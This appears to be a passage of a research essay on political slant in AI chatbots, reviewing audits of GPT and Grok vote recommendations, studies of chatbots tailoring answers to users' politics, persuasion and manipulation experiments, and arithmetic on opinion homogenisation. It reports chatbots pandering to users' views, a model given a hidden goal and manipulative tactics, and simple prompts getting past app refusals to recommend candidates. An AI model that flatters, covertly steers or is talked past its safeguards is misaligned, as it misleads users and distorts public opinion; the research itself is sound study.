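The paper also proposes a remedy and tests it on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply. A judge placed the trained model's answer on a scale between the two, and answers at the midpoint received the highest reward. The training software multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so that noncommittal answers with little content scored poorly. After about 500 prompts of each kind, Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, as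 graded by a different model from the one used in training.

So a developer can reduce covert slant with fairly few resources. But the method might not help with homogenisation. It defines the midpoint using one model's version of the left and the right, and if several companies trained towards the same midpoint, their chatbots would become more alike even as their slant decreased.

### Two models, two parties

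The best evidence that AI systems don't all give the same political message is an October 2026 test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races for Congress and governor, and told them to give one name without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent. They named the same candidate in fewer than 10 per cent of races.

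Each model's answers were nearly uniform, however. If half of a country consulted one model and half consulted the other, each half would hear only its own model's message. If one product were more popular, its message would dominate, and ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users.

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh ran 30 of the races again with web search turned off. GPT still chose Democrats in 24 races, chose a Republican in one and declined to choose in five. Grok no longer favoured Republicans. It declined to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was already in its weights, the internal numbers set during training, while Grok's came from what it searched for and where. Grok searched more on immigration, taxes and crime, and cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers.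 GPT searched more on healthcare and abortion, and relied heavily on Wikipedia and the Associated Press.

Thirty races is a small sample, and hidden text may have affected Grok's answers. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* mentions that each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Even so, the result suggests that models with similar training can become politically different products once companies add search tools and hidden instructions. Grok's difference seems to be recent. Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*, by one of Westwood's co-authors, reports that Americans who rated the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-wing. Since the difference appeared so quickly, it could also disappear if the product's owner changed course.

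### Why an app may answer differently

Convovo and the *Post* both used an API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. Most people instead use an app, which adds a system prompt, may search the web or remember earlier conversations, and may send a question to one of several models without showing which one. When Convovo put its voting question to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to name a candidate. OpenAI considers these refusals decisive because most people use the app. Parikh replied that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same picks.

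Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the website, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed more often. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests did not reliably close the gap. None of the nine benchmarks measured left–right slant, so the study is not evidence that apps lean more or less than APIs.

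It is also hard to guess how a model's answers will differ between its app and its API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both and found less hostility through the API, the opposite of what one would expect if apps had stricter safeguards. Companies also update their models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so an audit of a named model may soon be out of date.

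CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension. Just before the November 2026 elections, the extension sent a fixed list of political questions through their own accounts. Of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, only two recommended a candidate outright.

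The team repeated the exercise a week after the vote with 167 users, this time asking whom they *should have* voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually the Democrat. Either the end of the election or the question's past tense could explain why the app was less restrained than before. Either way, its earlier restraint came from a limited safeguard, and when that safeguard no longer applied, the app showed a lean like the one seen through the API. The picks were exactly as common with ChatGPT's memory of the user off as on, so ChatGPT was not tailoring them to flatter each user.

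### Do chatbots tell users what they want to hear?

Chatbots shift their answers towards the user's views, and how far they shift depends on how strongly the user signals those views. If they repeated every user's own opinion, there would be no common message to worry about.

AI systems' political answers shift most when the user states an identity. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan Pew questions, adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 per cent. On a finer measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The researchers attribute much of this difference to the default answers already being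 near the Democratic end, which left little room to move further left. Models that leaned further left by default also moved further right for the conservative asker, which fits that explanation, though the pattern is tentative with only six models.

Wording has a weaker effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for what they call ideological mimicry, on ten topics across the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for example about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Building a political assumption into the question produced a gap of 1.14 points, though part of that gap may reflect agreement with the assumption itself. Wording usually changed how strongly a model took a side.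 It reversed the side in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for the three that companies keep closed.

Longer conversations give chatbots more clues to a user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with different politics. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for personas with extreme views.

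Users sometimes ask for answers tailored to their politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a liberal Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help her vote strategically, and it linked to voter guides and described each race. It is hard to call this flattery, since a librarian would have done the same, but a conservative who made the equivalent request would presumably have received different guides.

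Tailoring was much weaker in the Princeton team's audit of real accounts. Each participant's account received every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two other models rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on that scale. After the election the shift was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. Memory did not change the political lean of the sources ChatGPT cited or how warmly it described the candidates. It did change the emphasis of answers, so that for Democrats, for example, the share naming the Republican candidate first fell from 56 to 48 per cent.

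The two audits conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of conversation. The personas in *AI Pandering* argued a position for several turns, while the Princeton participants' accounts sent identical, neutrally worded questions. Real use probably falls in between, because people choose their own words and follow up on the answers, but few play a character with consistent politics. It is also unclear whether people want political flattery, since participants in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

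### When tailoring cancels a common message

Whether tailoring removes a common pull depends on how complete it is. Let *v* be a person's view from 0 to 100, *d* the chatbot's default position, and *t* the fraction of the distance from *d* to *v* that the chatbot moves to meet the user. Its answer is then at *d* + *t*(*v* − *d*). If the person moves a fraction *w* (the pull weight) of the remaining distance towards that answer, then:

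new view = *v* + *w*(1 − *t*)(*d* − *v*)

Tailoring therefore reduces the pull weight. If *t* is 0.5, the pull is half as strong but still moves everybody towards *d*. It disappears only when *t* reaches 1. Above 1, the chatbot goes further than the user in the user's own direction, and opinions spread out.

The table applies this to five people who start at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with an invented default of 40 and an invented pull weight of 0.2.

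| Tailoring (*t*) | Views afterwards | Average | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 | 48 | 19.2 |
| Half (0.5) | 13, 31, 49, 67, 85 | 49 | 21.6 |
| Complete (1) | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 24 |
| Excessive (1.2) | 9, 30, 50, 71, 92 | 50.4 | 25 |

Nobody has measured *t* for ordinary use, but the Princeton figures suggest that it is small when memory is the only clue to a user's politics. Memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans 0.19 standard deviations apart, or less than 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. On news questions that the team asked both before and after the election, the average answer was more than 0.9 points to the Democratic side of neutral. The shared tilt was several times larger than the difference between the parties' answers. This ratio is rough, because the two figures come from different mixes of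 questions and the neutral point was set by the ratings of two AI judges.

The discount also differs between people. It is large for someone who mentions being a Republican, but almost zero for someone who disagrees with the default and asks a neutral question. The common pull is therefore strongest on people who reveal least about their politics, and there may be many of them. When the Princeton participants asked ChatGPT what it knew about them, it reported past conversations about politics, elections or government for only 41 per cent of them before the election and 50 per cent after it.

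A chatbot can tailor some parts of an answer and not others. For example, it might agree warmly with both a supporter and an opponent of stricter border controls but give them the same few considerations from the same sources. That could still narrow debate without bringing their opinions closer. If the facts and sources change as well, as they did for the personas in *AI Pandering*, little of the message stays the same.

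Even if chatbots strongly tailor their answers to each user, people on the left might all hear much the same thing, and people on the right another. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia took policy choices made by 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil, described each person to a model, and had the model choose on that person's behalf. In the main comparisons, the simulated people's preferences had between 0.4 and 10.5 per cent of the variance of the real people's, which means they were typically about 6 to 32 per cent as far from the average. One model that was given each Chilean's position between left and right reproduced 59 per cent of the real distance between the two camps, but only 6 per cent of the total variance. The study simulated people's choices and did not test chatbots' answers to real people, so it is only suggestive about what chatbot users would hear.

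## How far does ordinary use move a person's views?

Similar answers matter only if they change people's minds. In experiments, chatbots' answers do change people's views, but usually only a little. The study closest to everyday use found a shift of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When researchers instruct a chatbot to persuade people, opinions typically move 2 to 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and about a third of that shift or slightly more remains a month later. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use.

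### Reading a default summary

Many people use a chatbot as they would an encyclopaedia. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how this affects their political views. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 student campaign for courses on ethnic minority history. One group read Wikipedia's text. Another read summaries that GPT-4o had written in the role of a historian and teacher, with no political instruction. Two more groups read summaries that the researchers had told GPT-4o to frame in a liberal or a conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

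Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
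| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The last column shows each shift relative to the spread of opinion among participants. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Still, the default text had about half the effect of deliberately liberal text.

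The evidence for the default effect is fairly thin. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further statistical test found moderate evidence of no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, so this doesn't refute the overall result, but it is a reason to replicate the study. The study also compared the summaries with Wikipedia, so it measured the difference between the two sources, not how far either one moves readers from their initial views.

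The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views on them. He had thought a null result quite likely even for the obscure ones. The tenth of a point is therefore best read as an estimate for subjects on which people have few settled opinions. This limits how widely the finding applies, though people presumably turn to a chatbot most often for things they don't know much about.

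### Talking with no one trying to persuade

A conversation gives a chatbot more opportunity to influence someone than a summary does. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with the model, which was not instructed to take a side, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants sent between six and seven messages, well above the required two.

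About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, a typical answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale of 0 to 10. This figure can't be compared directly with the much smaller Yale result, because it counts movement in either direction and people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, this measure records a change of one point, even though the average opinion is the same.

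The standard deviation of opinion on the political questions rose by 0.11 points, the opposite of homogenisation, although the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have caused the rise, but they did not test this.

All six models had similar effects on opinion, which is consistent with the choice of chatbot making little difference. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed modest differences. A larger directional effect, the 5-percentage-point shift in the study of 31 models, came from models that the researchers had picked for their extreme positions.

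### Suggestions inside one's own sentences

People also encounter AI in email programs and word processors that finish their sentences. In an early test, Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone, and significantly more likely to say they agreed with it.

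*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 participants in all. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues instructed the model to favour one side of each question. The results therefore show how a slanted assistant can affect its users' attitudes, but not how slanted everyday writing tools are.

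In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw GPT-3.5 suggest phrases of about 24 words as they typed, all in favour of the tests, and could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

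People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so something about writing alongside the suggestions added to the effect of the arguments alone. Williams-Ceci offers several explanations and says the experiments can't distinguish between them. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or have the assistant's arguments freshest in mind when they take the survey.

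Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because these people chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from the unaided writers from the start. But they had the suggestions in front of them as they wrote, and Williams-Ceci thinks exposure alone may be enough to shift attitudes.

The second experiment dealt with the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand so they could compare each person's answers before and after. Those who wrote with the assistant, this time GPT-4, moved towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions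 reasonable and balanced.

### Chatbots under orders to persuade

Studies of deliberate persuasion suggest an upper limit on how far one ordinary conversation might move a person's views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these studies, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue, and measured participants' agreement before and after on a scale of 0 to 100. Conversations typically lasted nine minutes. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points on average towards the model's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal information would move people by 15.9 points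 on average, and initial opponents by 26.5.

The models were persuasive mostly because of the volume of information they gave. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement, while information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. Everyday answers are also full of facts, so they contain what seems to persuade people most, but they often include some facts for the other side, which a persuader would leave out.

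GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message that people only read, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. The same slant may therefore move people's views more in a discussion than it did in the Yale experiment, where people only read.

People who already have a favourite politician are harder to move. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than a campaign advertisement usually achieves. Nearly all of the effect came from people who had opposed the model's candidate. Accounts differ on which side moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that Trump voters moved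 3.9 points towards Harris, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters moved 2.3 points towards Harris.

The same researchers found shifts of about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was in a group of about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. This fits Karell's expectation that unfamiliar subjects leave more room for influence. It is less clear why Canadians and Poles, who were also choosing between national parties, moved so much further than Americans.

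Google DeepMind's manipulation studies help to separate the effect of taking a side from the effect of underhand tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for replacing India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. They told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one condition (explicit steering) and not to deceive or invent misinformation in another (non-explicit steering). A comparison group read cards with equally one-sided arguments.

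On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Yet 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering contained a manipulative tactic, against 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief, so most people were evidently moved by something other than manipulation. Non-explicit steering is still not ordinary use, because the model had the goal of winning people over to one side. The study also reports its results as odds of changing one's mind, which can't be compared directly with shifts in points.

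The effect of deliberate persuasion may be a less reliable upper limit on the effect of ordinary use than it looks. Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and people who know this can resist. Most users of the slanted writing assistant didn't notice the slant. Their views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of its range, which is slightly more than the average effect in the British persuasion experiments. A hidden slant can apparently move people as much as an open argument. The limit also applies only to the models in these studies, the newest of which date from 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model.

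### What pull weight do the results imply?

The pull weight *w*, the fraction of the distance to the AI's position that a person moves, makes these results comparable. The experiments report the shift but not the distance, so estimating *w* requires assuming where the person and the AI stood. The table uses plausible positions for both.

| Experiment | Shift | Assumed start and AI position | Implied *w* |
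|---|---|---|---|
| Default summaries, AI mildly liberal | 0.10 of a point | 3.47 and 4, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.19 |
| Default summaries, AI extremely liberal | 0.10 of a point | 3.47 and 5, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.07 |
| Slanted writing assistant | just under 0.5 of a point | 3 and 5, on a scale of 1 to 5 | just under 0.25 |
| British persuasion, initial opponents | 15.2 points | 25 and 100, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.20 |
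| American voters, opposed candidate | 3 points | 10 and 100, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.03 |

The effect of ordinary use on people's views depends heavily on how far the default text's position is from theirs. If GPT-4o's summaries were only mildly liberal, readers moved as large a fraction of the way toward them as opponents did in the British experiments, and the shift was small because the gap was small. If the summaries were strongly liberal, readers mostly resisted them. The estimate also uses Wikipedia readers' opinions as the starting point, which is only approximately right. The evidence supports nothing more precise than a range of about 0.03 to 0.25 for a single exposure, with the low end applying to subjects on which people have already taken sides.

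### How long does a change last?

Only two of these studies surveyed participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the American election study, about a third remained after a month. Both studies tested deliberate persuasion, while the studies of default summaries, neutral conversations and writing assistants measured opinions within the same session. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the smaller shifts from ordinary use fade faster.

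For people who use chatbots regularly, the total shift in their views depends heavily on how the remainder fades. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with a chatbot once a month, each conversation moves them by 1 point, and 40 per cent of that shift is left a month later. If it keeps shrinking at the same rate, the total levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If the remaining 40 per cent is permanent, the total after the twelfth conversation is 1 + 11 × 0.4, or 5.4 points. A single follow-up at one month can't distinguish the two. Both totals are probably too high, because they assume that the twelfth conversation moves the person as much as the first, and someone who has already moved towards the AI's position has less distance left to cover.

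### Why warnings worked in one setting and failed in another

In the second writing experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they started and others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Six months later, Orchinik and Rand (2026) reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short message before a conversation did reduce persuasion. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it cut the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent (margin of error 37 to 60 per cent), or about 2 points out of 100. The message said that chatbots can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

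The most likely explanation is that a warning helps people who have somebody to argue with. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against whatever the participant believed (for people near the middle, they picked a side at random), so a warned participant could recognise the attempt and push back. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports this kind of pushback. ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, in conversations with 2,144 Americans. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of this message cut persuasion by 28 per cent, and the people who had read it wrote and argued more. With autocomplete, users have no opponent to argue with, because the suggestion appears halfway through their own sentence and most of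 them think it is fair.

The wording of a warning may also matter. Science News likens the failed warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although Mor Naaman, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that participants were told plainly that the AI would be biased. A notice about mistakes prepares people for false statements but does little against true statements that all favour one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tried a vaguer notice about biases that AI companies try to correct, and it protected people significantly less than the partisan notice.

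No one has tried the same warning in both settings, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Chance could also have contributed, because the second writing experiment divided 1,097 people among several conditions and may have had too few in each to detect a modest benefit.

Default output is more like the writing assistant than the debater. A person who asks a neutral question about the border sees no attempt to persuade, and the slant in the answer may not come from an instruction that a warning could reveal. The 48 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how much a warning would help in everyday use.

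Familiarity with AI does not reliably protect people either. Research by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington found that people who knew more about AI models were less susceptible to them, according to Science News, but the study of 31 models found no such advantage.

Warnings also weaken good influence along with bad. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4 per cent of people who saw no warning gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1 per cent of those who read the strongest warning. Politicians are increasingly issuing such warnings themselves, and even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. If that suspicion grows, it will reduce chatbots' influence on opinion, but mainly among the people who feel it.

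### Judging a change by what deliberation does

We can't judge from the size of a shift whether people were right to make it. Hewitt and colleagues designed their experiment to address this, using a benchmark called DeliberationBench that compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as this process, Hewitt and colleagues count that as initial evidence that its influence is acceptable. People who disagree about which way opinion ought to move can still accept this test.

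The 65 proposals came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and the design of chatbots. Conversations with chatbots tended to move support for a proposal in the same direction as deliberation had. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the ones about chatbots, and it disappeared among people who had talked about travel.

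This is encouraging about the direction in which views moved, but deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, and the chatbots did not. People in a deliberative poll hear from one another, including people they would normally avoid, while each chatbot user hears from a machine.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their standard. A chatbot could reach the same result as a deliberative poll by worse means. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing material, and no choice is neutral. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration, one of the subjects on which people might most want such a check. A chatbot could sometimes be right where the poll was wrong, so they advise developers against training models to match the polls.

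### Outside the experiment

In all of these studies, researchers chose the topic and paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would, in their own time, have the long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI that persuade best. People who do start them may be unusually interested in politics, or unusually undecided, and either could change the size of the effect. But a chatbot can also bring up politics when the user asks about something else, and an experiment that assigns a policy question cannot measure that influence. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, imagines asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is a particular candidate's favourite.

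The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repeated use. Existing experiments measure one session, or two at most. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day for a year might gradually absorb its slant, learn to discount it, or come to trust the chatbot more. Karell raises the possibility that small effects accumulate, and says only further research can tell.

Vargiu and Nai point out that, outside the laboratory, a chatbot competes with the contrasting messages of a real campaign, and people can ignore any source they like. The follow-up surveys partly address this. The American participants spoke to the chatbot in late summer 2024, and about a third of the effect remained after a month of the presidential campaign. But they had spoken to the chatbot only once, while the campaign continued every day.

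The chatbots in the election study seldom changed which candidate a person planned to vote for. According to the political scientist Lisa Argyle, they made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. Google DeepMind's policy experiments came closest to measuring action. Talking to the model made people more willing to sign a petition for the cause than reading the cards did, but not significantly more willing to give up part of their pay for it.

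## How large a shift would that make across a population?

The shift is probably small at present. If chatbots influence only the 8 per cent of Americans who ask them about elections, even a fairly strong pull moves average opinion by less than a fifth of a point on a scale of 0 to 100. If they influence half the population, the same pull moves the average by a full point and narrows the spread of opinion by about 9 per cent. Which case is closer to the truth depends mostly on how much political content people encounter while using AI for other purposes, which nobody has measured.

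### Who asks chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few use them for election information. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults about three weeks before the midterm elections. Eight per cent were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Of these, 76 per cent wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71 per cent wanted to check whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions about how to vote. That last group is about 3 per cent of all adults.

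News use is slightly higher. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that the share of people worldwide who get news from a chatbot each week rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, though only 1 per cent call AI their main source. Press Gazette points out that there was no such rise in Britain or the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 per cent of US adults use chatbots for news. When Pew Research Center asked in August 2025 how often people got news this way, 9 per cent said often or sometimes and another 16 per cent said rarely, so a simpler question probably misses many occasional users.

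Most people who do ask a chatbot are not the ones it could most easily persuade. In the Reuters Institute survey, 19 per cent of those extremely interested in news used chatbots for it, against 7 per cent of those with little interest. Use was also above average on the far left (16 per cent) and the far right (15 per cent). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, an article on a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, found that 15 per cent were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. In the same poll, the figure was only 9 per cent among voters who had not yet chosen a party for Congress.

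Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 50 per cent and 49 per cent. Democrats use AI more at work. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used it frequently there in the first quarter of 2026. The gap becomes statistically insignificant once they account for education, and reverses when they also account for occupation and industry. Democrats more often have jobs in which people use AI, which explains the gap. The unadjusted gap still matters here because AI's effect on a population's average opinion depends on who uses the tools, whatever their reason for using them.

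### Meeting politics on the way to something else

All of these questions are about people who went looking for news or politics, but people can also come across political claims while drafting a memo about hiring rules, summarising a history chapter or checking what a tariff is. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 per cent of employed adults use chatbots for work, and that 60 per cent of all adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In the poll of registered voters, 62 per cent planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as planned to ask a chatbot.

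Not all of those searches produce an AI summary. The Reuters Institute observed that Google in Britain withheld them for searches about the latest news but showed them for background questions related to the news. Much of the influence of framing comes through background information, so this safeguard may not cover the searches that matter most for political belief.

The table lists possible values for the share of people that AI reaches with political content. The 44 per cent figure comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in which roughly 56 per cent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics.

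| Who is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| US adults using chatbots for 2026 election information | 8% |
| People worldwide getting news from chatbots weekly | 10% |
| US adults using chatbots for news | 13% |
| US registered voters likely to ask a chatbot about candidates | 15% |
| US adults who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | up to 44% |
| US adults using chatbots for anything | 49% |
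| US adults reading AI summaries in search results | 60% |

The lower rows count contact that is often brief or unrelated to politics. This contact may also influence readers less, because someone who glances at a summary above the search results hasn't chosen to ask an AI. People who do choose to ask are more likely to trust the answers. Among chatbot users, 44 per cent trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent among non-users.

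### The arithmetic

Suppose a user's view is *x*, the AI's position is *a*, and the pull weight is *w*. After using the AI, the user's view is:

(1 − *w*)*x* + *wa*

This is the earlier rule for tailored answers, without the tailoring. The users' average moves by *w*(*a* − mean), because every user moves the same fraction of the distance to *a*. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original value, because multiplying by (1 − *w*) brings users closer together, while adding *wa* moves them all equally.

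Most populations also contain people who don't use the AI. If the share of users is *p*, and users start with the same average and the same standard deviation *s* as everybody else, then:

- change in the population's average = *pw*(*a* − mean)
- new variance = *p*(1 − *w*)²*s*² + (1 − *p*)*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*w*²(*a* − mean)²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The last term is there because users and non-users now have different averages, which adds a little spread.

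If a population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, an AI at 40 with a pull weight of 0.2 moves its users down 2 points on average. If 8 per cent of people are users, the population's average falls by 0.16 points, to 49.84, and the standard deviation falls by about 1.4 per cent, to 24.64. If half are users, the average falls by 1 point and the standard deviation by about 9 per cent, to 22.66.

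In both cases the spread changes by a larger proportion than one might guess from the average. An AI at 40 pulls someone at 90 down by 10 points and someone at 10 up by 6. These movements mostly cancel in the average, but both reduce the spread.

With these numbers, a user who starts between 50 and 52.5 ends up on the other side of the midpoint. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 4 per cent of users would cross it, or 0.3 per cent of the population in the smaller case and 2 per cent in the larger. Either share could decide a very close referendum.

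The size of the shift also depends on the users' starting average. If there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, averaging 30 and 70 respectively, and each group used chatbots at the workplace rates that Bloom and Makridis found, the users' average would be about 48. Users would then move about 1.6 points instead of 2, because they would start closer to the AI's position.

### Smaller weights, fading and repetition

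The pull weight of 0.2 is an assumption, although the Financial Times has used the same figure. It is near the top of the 0.03 to 0.25 range that the experiments imply for a single exposure, and several of those experiments used models instructed to take a side.

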